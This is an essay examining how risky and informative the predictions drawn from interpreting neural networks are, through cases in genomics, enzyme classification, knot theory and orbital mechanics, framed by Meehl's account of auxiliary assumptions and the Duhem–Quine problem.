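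### A spacing of 10.5 base pairs

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) reported a number with units that came from a neural network. The study concerned transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns called motifs and help switch genes on or off. The network, BPNet, reads 1,000 base pairs of mouse DNA and predicts how strongly four of these proteins bind at every position. On chromosomes left out of training, it predicted the locations of binding peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment did.

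They used a contribution score for each DNA letter, which measures how much that letter adds to the predicted binding, rather than a sparse autoencoder. Around the motif for a protein called Nanog, the scores rose and fell with a period of 10.5 base pairs, give or take 0.3. They then used the network as a simulator, placing a Nanog motif in random DNA, adding a second motif at various distances, and recording the predicted binding, which rose and fell with the same period.

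The period needs no calibration, because the network's input is already a sequence of base pairs. It also corresponds to a full turn of the DNA double helix, which takes 10 to 11 base pairs. Two motifs a whole number of turns apart face the same way, and Nanog seems to bind best when its partners are on the same side of the helix.

The researchers found this number in the model rather than predicting it beforehand. If we treat it as a prediction anyway, its riskiness depends heavily on the background range. If any period from 2 to 50 base pairs seemed possible, a correct range of 10.2 to 10.8 would score 0.99 on Meehl's index. But a biologist would say that if binding along DNA has a short regular rhythm at all, it is probably that of the helix. With a background of 10 to 11, the score is 0.40. It is more surprising that the rhythm appeared for Nanog and not for the other three proteins.

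Avsec and colleagues checked the period in two further ways. Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tend to lie a multiple of about 10.5 base pairs apart, and measured Nanog binding is stronger at those distances. However, the network was trained on the same binding measurements, and the researchers suggest that it learned the period from them. These checks show that the pattern is present in the data, but they don't test it on new data. *MEPP* offers some independent support. It applied a different statistical method to Nanog measurements from an older type of experiment and found Sox2 motifs spaced around Nanog motifs with a period of roughly 10 base pairs.

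They also faced an ancestry problem like the protein laboratory's. The mouse genome is full of old viral sequences that copied themselves many times, and every copy has its motifs the same distances apart. These sequences accounted for 83% of the most frequent exact spacings between motifs, so counting common spacings would mostly have rediscovered the viruses. The researchers removed these sequences before testing which motifs tend to occur near each other.

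### What the gene editing tested

To test this by intervention, they chose one region of a mouse chromosome with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and rhythmic Nanog binding. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change a few letters in one motif or the other, made three separate cell lines for each change, and measured the binding of both proteins again.

| Motif destroyed | Binding measured | Network's prediction, and result | Expected without the network? |
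|---|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Sox2 | binding at the motif disappears | almost certainly |
| Nanog | Nanog | binding disappears at the motif and weakens nearby | the first part probably; the second less so |
| Sox2 | Nanog | binding falls across the region | perhaps |
| Nanog | Sox2 | no noticeable change | perhaps |

All four results agreed with the network. Losing a protein when its motif is destroyed is weak evidence for anything subtle, but that result was still informative for Nanog because earlier studies had disagreed about what its motif is. The interesting prediction is that Nanog depends on Sox2 but Sox2 does not depend on Nanog. If we count the last two rows and the weakening of Nanog nearby as three open yes-or-no questions, random guessing would get all three right 1 time in 8. An informed guess would have done better, because biologists already knew that the two proteins touch each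 other and that Sox2 helps to open up tightly packed DNA.

This is a riskier test than most in the field, and the intervention was in living cells. But it covers a single region that the researchers chose because it showed the pattern, and the three cell lines show only that the result is repeatable there. In the main text, the researchers also compare predicted and measured binding by eye, without stating how far Nanog binding should have fallen or how far it did. They could have used BPNet to predict the size of the fall. That would have been a risky prediction, because the network is much better at predicting the shape of binding than the amount. Its predictions of total binding correlated with the measurements at 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments.

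The editing also did not test the 10.5-base-pair spacing, since destroying a motif does not change the distance between motifs. To test the spacing, researchers could insert extra letters between the two motifs. Inserting five letters would turn the second motif to the opposite side of the helix, which should reduce Nanog binding. Inserting ten or eleven would return it to about its original side, and binding should recover. If researchers tested insertions of 0, 5, 10, 16 and 21 letters, the versions with 0, 10 and 21 should all bind more Nanog than those with 5 and 16. A random order would fit that prediction 1 time in 10, and repeating the experiment at a second region would lower the chance of both results fitting to 1 in 100.

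Even a successful prediction would not explain the periodicity. Avsec and colleagues suggest that Nanog may touch its partner proteins directly, or that it may prefer the outward-facing side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome. Both explanations imply a period matching that of the DNA helix, so measuring the period more precisely would not help to choose between them.

### Finding the instrument inside the model

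*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, July 2026), by members of the same group, introduces a method called PISA. Earlier contribution scores summed a letter's effect over the whole predicted profile, so a letter that raised the signal in one place and lowered it in another could appear to do nothing. PISA scores each letter's effect at each position in the profile separately.

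One of PISA's first uses was to expose an experimental artefact. To map nucleosomes in yeast, researchers digest the DNA with an enzyme called MNase and sequence the pieces that nucleosomes protected. MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, and PISA showed that a network trained on such maps had learned a good deal about these preferences. McAnany and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the ends of each protected piece, which are about 150 base pairs apart. A letter that helps to position a nucleosome should shift both ends, whereas the enzyme's preference affects only the nearby end. They subtracted the scores for one end from those for the other to isolate the enzyme's share, then trained a second network on what remained after removing that share.

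The same concern applies to the Alzheimer's study, because fragment lengths in blood also depend on enzymes and on how people handle the samples.

With the cleaned-up network, the group made two kinds of prediction about yeast. For the first, they simulated inserting a strong nucleosome-positioning motif at every point in the genome and found 4,498 barriers, places that block the motif's influence. More than half lie within 100 base pairs of a boundary that other researchers had found with Micro-C, a technique that measures which parts of the genome touch each other. If Micro-C boundaries were about as numerous as barriers and spread evenly across yeast's 12 million base pairs, a random position would be that close to one about 7% of the time. Random positions within promoters, the stretches of DNA where genes start, would be a fairer comparison. They would match more often, because both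 barriers and boundaries tend to occur at promoters.

The second kind was a set of designs. The researchers used a search program to look for up to three single-letter changes that would move a nucleosome off a particular site near the yeast gene *PHO5*. In the main design, two of the changes created a new motif for the protein Abf1, and the network predicted that the nucleosome would slide to the right. They made the yeast strain, and the nucleosome moved as predicted. Of the two other designs they tested, one shifted the nucleosome to the left, as predicted, and the other failed because the network was wrong about a stable nucleosome at the site.

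Two successes out of three is a strong result compared with three random changes, which would seldom move a nucleosome at all. It is less impressive compared with what a yeast biologist might do without the network, because Abf1 was already known to push nucleosomes aside, and about half of the program's 409 searches arrived at a new motif for either Abf1 or a similar protein, Reb1. The network added the exact position and the direction of the shift. The group could measure how much that helps by placing Abf1 motifs by rule of thumb and counting how often the nucleosome moves to the intended side. Publishing the failed design was still useful because it gives readers a first rough idea of how often the network is wrong.

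### A drug combination for liver cancer

In *JEPA-Anything*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one type of network on subjects including cells, weather and molecules. They also recover a known law of planetary motion from simulated orbits. The network divides its internal state into a few separate blocks, which they call factors. They used the factors of a biological model to choose a combination treatment for liver cancer. The treatment combines IL-18, a protein that stimulates immune cells, with a drug that blocks CD73, an enzyme that tumours can use to suppress those cells.

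They tested the combination on cancer cells mixed with immune cells, on miniature tumours grown from patients' cells, on fragments of real tumours, and in mice. In three miniature tumours and three fragments, the combination killed more tumour cells than either treatment alone or no treatment.

Anyone would expect two immune treatments to have some effect. If each helps a little and their effects simply add up, the combination will nearly always come out best of the four conditions, whether or not the network had learned anything useful. If the treatments did nothing, the combination would come out best 1 time in 4 in any one comparison, and much less often in all of several. Cui and colleagues give no effect sizes, and they don't say how many combinations they considered or exactly how the factors led to this one. A riskier prediction would have been that the combination kills more cells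 than the two separate effects added together, by a stated amount. Testing a few combinations that the network ranked low would also show whether its ranking predicts results.

### Letters that make an enzyme pause

In *SeqMaestro* (2026), Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues mostly avoid using the network. They fit simple models, such as short decision trees, directly to DNA or RNA sequences, using some properties proposed by a language model. This produces a readable rule, so nobody has to interpret a feature. The language model may recall the answer from its training data, so in several runs the researchers withheld the names of the proteins involved.

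One rule concerns RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA and often pauses while doing so. In a dataset of about 250,000 pause sites and as many other sites, models using ten properties distinguished the two with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96. Many of the useful properties involved the letter G at or just before the pause. In a gene-editing experiment, a stretch of 377 base pairs that produced RNA with no Gs almost eliminated pausing near the start of one human gene. Reversing the stretch, which puts Gs back into the RNA, restored pausing.

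The reversed stretch is an excellent control because it shows that inserting 377 base pairs does not by itself stop the pausing. So there is good evidence that G matters, but it is less clear that the model predicted this. Earlier studies had already reported G at the pause site and ten letters before it. Saveliev and colleagues also cite a separate publication for the experiment, and the experiment counts as a successful prediction only if the model's result came first.

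Another of their checks is closer to what Meehl complained about. They found that messenger RNAs whose translation survives the loss of the protein eIF4E have more G and C at certain positions, and they predicted that these RNAs would also bind more eIF4E. Existing data supported this, with a *p*-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. But with 1,195 RNAs in each group, even an AUROC of 0.52 would be significant, and G and C content is related to many things in a cell.

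### Enzyme classes

The enzyme study comes closest to the protein laboratory's methods. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask whether features from the protein model ESMC reveal which reaction an enzyme carries out. They use a published autoencoder with 16,384 features and labels written by GPT-5. Biochemists sort enzymes by reaction into seven main classes, such as hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, and then into many subclasses.

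On 974 test enzymes, a simple classifier given only the list of the 64 most active features in each protein picked the correct subclass out of 161 for 79% of them. BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known sequence, was correct for 80%. Adding the strength of each feature raised the classifier's accuracy to 86%. The classifier also made predictions for the 123 proteins for which BLASTp found no match.

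The harder test was to leave out a whole subclass during training and then predict the main class of its members. Predictions from the features were right 47.7% of the time. The study's baseline, picking one of the seven classes at random, is right 14.3% of the time and is very easy to beat. Always answering "hydrolase" would be right for about 23% of the enzymes in the full collection, and a classifier that used only counts of three-letter runs in the sequence reached 26.6%. The features were nearly twice as accurate as this crude sequence method. Their accuracy ranged from 68% for hydrolases to 23% for isomerases, which rearrange the atoms within a molecule.

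This prediction was risky because the classifier could easily have done no better than the three-letter counts. But the enzymes' classes were already in the database, and the test shows only that the features contain information about those classes. It does not show that GPT-5's labels are right, because the classifier never uses them. The researchers also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. They found these by searching existing annotations for words such as "kinase", not by using the features, and have not tested any in the laboratory.

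The researchers could use their own figures to make a riskier prediction. They could choose 50 of these proteins, write down the main class the features indicate for each, and predict that laboratory tests will confirm at least 20. This prediction would succeed about 89% of the time if the features work as well on unknown proteins as they did on the omitted subclasses, and about 3% of the time if they are no better than three-letter counts.

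## How risky were the predictions drawn from models in physics and mathematics?

A single exception refutes a mathematical claim about every knot, whereas a method for predicting what enzymes do can be wrong half of the time and still be useful. Physical laws are almost as easy to refute, because a law with a slightly wrong exponent gives badly wrong answers over a large enough range of distances.

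An exact prediction isn't necessarily new, though. In the best-known physics cases, researchers already knew the law and wanted to see whether a network could help them rediscover it. Such a rediscovery tests the method but adds nothing to our knowledge of the world. It is also less risky than it looks, because researchers who know the answer can adjust their method until the answer appears. In one case from knot theory, nobody knew the answer beforehand.

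### Measuring the space around a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. One is the signature, $\sigma(K)$, a whole number that limits which surfaces in four dimensions can have the knot *K* as their edge. Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has a unique "hyperbolic" shape and therefore a definite volume, $\mathrm{vol}(K)$.

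Close to the knot, this space ends in a doughnut-shaped surface that unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram, the meridian *μ*, goes the short way around the knot, and the other, the longitude *λ*, runs along the knot's whole length. Mathematicians write both sides as complex numbers, which record direction as well as length.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the geometry of a knot might be related to its signature. They trained a small network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots they had held back, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. They then calculated how sensitive the network's error *L* was to each input $x_i$, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

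$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This technique, called gradient saliency, ranks the network's inputs rather than its internal features. It avoids the labelling problem because each input already has an exact definition. The two components of the meridian and the length of the longitude stood out. A new network given only these three inputs did as well as the original.

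The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

Re stands for the real part of a complex number. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and it grows as the parallelogram leans further. A straight-line formula using only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope seems to contain all the information the network used. The slope is usually close to twice the signature. For example, the knot 12a52 has a signature of −8 and a slope of −18.6.

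It is hard to say how much the network contributed. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the proof, also describes simple scatter plots in which one component of the meridian had the strongest and most surprising correlation with the signature. A patient mathematician might have noticed that correlation without a network. But the network provided evidence that three measurements were enough to predict the signature, which narrowed the search for a formula.

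### Two conjectures that failed

The group first conjectured from the plots that when the absolute value of a hyperbolic knot's signature is larger than the square root of its volume, the signature and the real part of the meridian have the same sign. In psychology, a prediction about direction like this would concern averages and test very little, but this one covered every hyperbolic knot, so one exception would refute it.

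The group also conjectured a limit on the size of the gap between slope and signature. It proposed that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2$$

The conjecture is harder to refute than it looks because it doesn't give values for the constants. If someone found a knot with a large gap, larger constants could still make the conjecture hold for that knot. To refute it, the mathematicians needed an infinite sequence of knots in which the gap eventually exceeds what any choice of constants allows.

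The conjecture held in several large datasets, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. The researchers then deliberately built some 36,000 unusual knots by repeating short braid patterns, and found counterexamples among them.

Davies and colleagues explain what goes wrong. Take a few neighbouring strands of a knot, all running in the same direction, and give them a large number of full twists. The slope and the signature then change at steady rates:

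| Strands twisted together | Change in slope per twist | Change in 2*σ* per twist | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −9 | −8 | 1 |
| 4 | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| 5 | −25 | −24 | 1 |

With three strands, the gap grows by about 1 per twist, while the volume never exceeds a fixed limit. Enough twists therefore produce a counterexample to the conjecture, however large the constants are.

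The same table refutes the conjecture about signs. If one pair of strands gets 17 twists for every 8 opposite twists of a group of three, the slope changes by −4 × 17 + 9 × 8 = +4, and twice the signature changes by −4 × 17 + 8 × 8 = −4. Repeating this enough times makes the slope large and positive and the signature large and negative. The real part of the meridian always has the same sign as the slope, so it is positive while the signature is negative, which contradicts the conjecture.

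The large datasets missed this because they contained small knots and random knots. A full twist of three strands takes six crossings, so a knot with 16 crossings has room for only two, and a random knot with 80 crossings will hardly ever twist the same three strands repeatedly. If a claim holds for a million random knots, we can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than about 1 in 330,000 knots drawn in the same way. That would be excellent evidence about typical knots, but it could not establish the conjecture, which was about all knots.

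The corrected version adds another geometric measurement, which had also ranked high in the saliency analysis:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that cannot shrink to a point. Repeated twisting creates such loops. Halving the radius makes the permitted gap eight times as large, which is how the bound allows for the counterexamples. The group proved that a single constant *c* works for every hyperbolic knot. It also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times. This matches the table, where the gap grows only for odd numbers of strands.

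### What the exact formula made possible

The theorem doesn't give a value for *c*. The highest value the group found for any knot was just under 0.234, and it conjectured that *c* never has to exceed 0.3. This is a very risky prediction because anyone can use free software to calculate the slope, signature, volume and injectivity radius of a new knot, and a single value above 0.3 would refute it.

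The group replaced the conjecture about signs with the safer conjecture that the share of knots obeying the rule approaches 100% as the number of crossings grows. No single knot can refute this, and the known exceptions don't count against it, but it is still precise enough that somebody could prove or disprove it.

A proved formula can also answer questions that the network was never trained on. Dehn surgery removes a tube around a knot and glues it back differently, as specified by a fraction *q*/*p*. The new space is usually hyperbolic too, and the fractions for which it is not are called exceptional. Davies and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that every exceptional fraction lies within 6/*p* of −slope(*K*). Mathematicians can therefore use the signature, which comes from a different branch of the subject, to estimate roughly where these fractions lie. One well-studied knot has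 a signature of −8 and a slope of about −18.2, so its exceptional fractions should be near 16 or 18.2. The known ones are 16, 17, 18, 18.5, 19 and 20.

The formula also gives a lower limit on the complexity of the surfaces that a knot can bound in four dimensions:

$$g_4(K) \ge \frac{|\mathrm{slope}(K)|}{4} - \frac{c}{4}\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

Here $g_4$ is the smallest number of handles such a surface can have. A network that predicts signatures correctly 78% of the time could not have established a limit like this for even one knot.

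The same project used saliency on a 40-year-old problem about symmetry. Mathematicians attach a polynomial to certain pairs of permutations, and they suspected they could calculate it from an unlabelled graph. The saliency analysis highlighted one kind of edge, which led the group to a way of splitting the graph into two simpler parts. Davies and colleagues proved a formula that gives the polynomial from one particular split, then conjectured that every split of the same type gives the right answer. They found no exception in about 3 million graphs from smaller cases and more than 130,000 from larger ones. A single wrong polynomial would refute the conjecture, but a check of this size can fail to find one. The knot datasets were about as large and did not contain the counterexamples.

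### Newton's law from a network that started with half of it

Newton's law of gravitation is the usual test for methods that aim to extract physical laws from networks. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For every pair of bodies, the network calculates an interaction $e_{ij}$ from their relative position. It then calculates each body's acceleration:

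$$a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j} e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ji} = -e_{ij}$$

The $v_i$ are adjustable numbers, one for each body. This design builds in two of Newton's laws of motion: acceleration is force divided by mass, and the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite. If the network predicts accelerations well, *e* has to behave like a force and *v* like a mass. The network still has to learn how the force depends on distance and what the masses are.

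After training, the researchers applied symbolic regression to 500 examples of *e*. The best of more than 100 million candidate formulas was

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

This is Newton's inverse-square law, because the arrow $\vec{r}$ itself has length *r*.

The exponent was less risky than it seems. The search program could only add, subtract, multiply and divide, so it could produce *r*² or *r*³ but not *r* to the power 2.01. It selected 2 from a short list of whole numbers rather than measuring the exponent with a margin of error.

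The masses are a better test. The network was never given them, and excluding the sun's, they span about nine powers of ten. Its estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The errors were also largest where physics would lead us to expect them. Gravity accelerates a body by the same amount whatever its own mass, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on, and the network estimated their masses poorly.

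The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose orbits began to drift after several months. Over three further years, the formula with the new masses predicted orbits as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

The data, however, come from NASA's Horizons system, which supplies calculated orbits. Astronomers produce these by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the network was partly recovering a law already built into its training data. Lemos and colleagues call the result a rediscovery and say it depended on Newton's laws of motion, spherical symmetry and helpful choices of units. Their work shows that this method can find a force law when researchers already know what a force does.

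### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a network much less help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

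To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further on examples of the true gravitational force and asked it to predict the force elsewhere. A network that already represented orbits in terms of forces should have found this easy, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used symbolic regression to find the law that best described its predictions in five different samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was

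$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. Three of the five laws don't include distance at all. As a control, the researchers trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample.

Some of this failure may have been unavoidable. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. The mass does make the sun wobble, but the network received positions rounded into bins 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), and Jupiter moves our sun by only about a third of that. The control model had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. However, missing masses cannot explain why the network's forces failed to follow distance.

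The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | one solar system, in which all the bodies attract one another | 10 million simulated systems, in which planets ignore one another |
| Positions | continuous numbers | 7,000 bins for each coordinate |
| Built-in physics | Newton's second and third laws | none |
| Training task | predict accelerations | predict the next position |
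| What the formula describes | the part of the network that acts as a force | forces predicted after further training |
| Result | Newton's law | a different wrong law for each sample |

The built-in physics probably matters most. The network that Lemos and colleagues designed can compute accelerations from positions only by first computing a force between two bodies, so it cannot predict well if that force is badly wrong. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, each planet repeats the same ellipse, so a network can predict its next position by continuing the curve, as Kepler could before Newton, without calculating any force.

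*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. It first found that the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues represented space poorly. The transformer treats each bin as a separate symbol, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. The best linear readout of a bin's position had an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances this badly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

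Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They used probes to look for two kinds of information in its activations:

| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction of later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
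| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

The reason is simple. If Δ*t* is the time between positions and *a* is the acceleration, the next position is roughly

$$\vec{r}_{next} \approx 2\vec{r}_{now} - \vec{r}_{previous} + \vec{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

A network that receives only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them, which also averages out the noise.

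So the network that represented Newton's force more precisely was the worse predictor. Researchers choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have kept the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they could find forces with probes only because they knew to look for them. Someone studying an unknown law would not have that knowledge.

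Planets in these simulations do follow ellipses, so the ellipse is a correct description, but it stops working when conditions change. If a passing object pushed the planet, an ellipse fitted to the last hundred positions would give the wrong path, while a calculation from two positions after the push would still work. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks will work better in unfamiliar situations. An experiment with pushed planets would be a risky test of that idea, because the two networks should predict different positions.

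### A slope of −1.4991

Cui and colleagues, whose network also suggested the liver cancer treatment, used its factors to look for Kepler's third law. This law relates how often a planet goes round, *f*, to the size of its orbit, *a*. In the units of their simulation, it is

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,a^{-3/2}$$

They trained the network on simulated positions and velocities, extracted frequencies from its internal state, and plotted them against orbit size on logarithmic scales. The law implies a straight line with a slope of −1.5. They found a slope of −1.4991, with an *R*² of 0.99999999.

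This looks like a very precise point prediction that came true, but they knew the exponent in advance, and they give no margin of error for the slope. We can estimate one from the other figures. If the *R*² describes the fitted line and there were *n* orbits, the standard error of the slope is

$$1.4991\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2\,(n-2)}}$$

For 20 orbits the standard error is about 0.000035, so −1.5 is about 25 standard errors from the fitted slope. Taken literally, the test rejects Kepler's law. The likely cause is a small numerical error in the analysis, since the slope is off by only 0.06%. Cui and colleagues could have avoided the problem by stating beforehand that any slope within 0.001 of −1.5 would count as agreement.

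More seriously, a network could pass this test without learning any physics. A planet returns to the same position and velocity once per orbit, so anything calculated from them also repeats once per orbit, including the activity of an untrained network with random settings. The match with Kepler's law may come entirely from the simulated orbits. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show whether training makes any difference, but Cui and colleagues analysed only a single run of the trained network.

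### Formulas that fit and are still wrong

Accurate prediction didn't guarantee the right law in the orbit studies, where the right law was known. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, examined the same issue in current research. They collected 118 problems from six scientific fields, with data and published formulas for each, and asked 14 language models to find better formulas. The models analysed the data directly, so nobody had to interpret a feature, but a formula extracted from inside a network would need to pass the same tests.

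The researchers scored each formula on how well it fitted data withheld from the models and on its scientific validity. The validity score is the share of requirements from the literature that the formula meets, such as behaving sensibly at extreme values. They then compared pairs of models on the same problem. The better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in only 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, counting ties in validity as half. Chance would give 50%. When one formula fitted much better than the other, the figure rose only to 66.4%. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak in the curve, that does not exist.

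The validity score rewards agreement with what scientists already accept, so it would penalize a correct formula that overturned an accepted constraint. This weakness probably affects few of the 118 problems, and an invented peak is an error regardless of which constraints scientists accept.

Language models can also repeat laws from memory. When Huang and colleagues gave the models only the names and descriptions of each problem's variables, with no data, Claude Opus 5.5 still reproduced 44.1% of the published formulas. A language model that appears to discover one of these formulas from data may have remembered it instead, and Newton's law must be among those that models remember best.

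To test whether models could discover a law rather than recall it, the researchers built simulated worlds in which the published law has been changed, for example by adding a term. A model chooses which measurements to take and tries to find the altered law. It scores 0.5 for giving the published form and 1 for the complete new one. GPT-6 averaged 0.72, and no other model averaged more than 0.59. GPT-6's score on a problem's real data was almost unrelated to its score in the matching simulated world (correlation 0.06), so fitting real measurements well was a poor guide to whether it could find the structure behind them.

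Researchers could test the orbit methods in a similar way. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark that changes the *r*² in Newton's law to $r^{1.5}$. Under that law, the frequency of a circular orbit would be proportional to $a^{-1.25}$, so the analysis by Cui and colleagues should produce a slope of −1.25. The search program that Lemos and colleagues used could not find this law because its formulas could not include a power of 1.5.

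## What does a failed or successful prediction establish?

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting away from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's laws. Few of them doubted the laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it should be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found the planet he proposed. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the irregularity in 1915.

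Both failed predictions depended on Newton's laws and on other assumptions, such as that the list of known planets was complete, and the failures did not show which was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that this problem is general. As Gershman (2019) explains, the Duhem–Quine thesis holds that the problem has no solution, because a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions are tested together, "as a corporate body".

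The protein laboratory would have the same problem if it predicted a rise of 3 to 5 degrees for its new variant but measured a rise of 0.4 degrees.

### What else had to be true

Meehl wrote out the parts of a prediction in 1990:

$$T \cdot A_1 \cdot A_2 \cdot C_p \cdot C_n \rightarrow O$$

*T* is the theory, the *A*s are auxiliary theories, $C_p$ is the assumption that other things are equal, $C_n$ is the assumption that the researchers carried out the experiment as described, and *O* is the predicted observation. If *O* does not appear, we can conclude only that at least one item on the left is false.

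Meehl gave the example of a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To test it, a psychologist falsely tells some students that they failed an exam, asks them to make up stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. If the expected difference does not appear, the theory may be wrong. But the stories may also be a poor measure, and the false grade may have made good students angry instead of anxious. Meehl thought that the auxiliary assumptions behind such a test were often as doubtful as the theory, and that they could be less likely to all be true than the theory was.

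The protein laboratory's prediction has these parts:

| Meehl's part | In the protein laboratory | Check before the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | the world matches the model: the pattern that activates the feature makes proteins more stable | none, since this is what the experiment tests |
| Auxiliary theory | the feature is stable: the same feature scored the calibration variants and the new one | rescore the old variants |
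| Auxiliary theory | the label is right: the feature responds to the pattern the researchers copied | score sequences with the pattern, and close imitations without it |
| Auxiliary theory | the calibration carries over to the new variant | predict measured variants left out of the fit |
| Auxiliary theory | the measurement works | measure proteins with known melting temperatures |
| Other things equal | copying the pattern does nothing else to the enzyme, such as making it clump | test for clumping at lower temperatures |
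| Conditions | the laboratory made the protein it designed | sequence the gene |

The check on the label follows *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that treats a feature's description as a hypothesis about when the feature is active. The survey adds that a test should change only details that are irrelevant under that description. A feature for a grammatical pattern should stay active when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not. If the protein feature responds to salt bridges, it should stay active when the researchers replace one positively charged amino acid with another.

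Meehl pointed out in 1978 that auxiliaries cause less trouble in physics because the theory of the instrument often overlaps with the theory under test. Physicists explain how a particle accelerator works with much the same physics that they use it to study. In psychology, a theory of personality has no bearing on whether an inkblot test works. The protein laboratory has auxiliaries of both kinds. Biochemists understand why heated proteins unfold, so they have good reason to rely on the melting temperature, but nothing in biochemistry implies that a feature keeps its meaning in an artificial sequence.

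Interpretability papers seldom list their assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers. None had a section on assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Lin and Liu report finding no such section in a sample of 30 papers either, but the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text.

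### How much a failure counts

Suppose the hypothesis and its rival start level, at 0.50 each. The prediction succeeds 95% of the time if the hypothesis and all its auxiliaries hold, and 5% of the time otherwise. If the auxiliaries all hold with probability *a*, whether or not the hypothesis is true, then a true hypothesis succeeds with probability

$$0.95a + 0.05(1-a) = 0.05 + 0.9a$$

For *a* = 0.6 this is 0.59, so a true hypothesis fails 41% of the time and a false one fails 95% of the time. After a failure, the probability of the hypothesis is

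$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.41}{0.5 \times 0.41 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.30$$

The same calculation for other values gives:

| Probability that the auxiliaries hold | Hypothesis after a failure | Hypothesis after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

More reliable auxiliaries barely change how much a success supports the hypothesis, but they make a failure count much more strongly against it. A probability of 0.6 that all the auxiliaries hold is not especially pessimistic. The table of parts contains six, and if each independently has a 92% chance of holding, all six hold only 61% of the time. To reach 0.95, each would need about a 99% chance.

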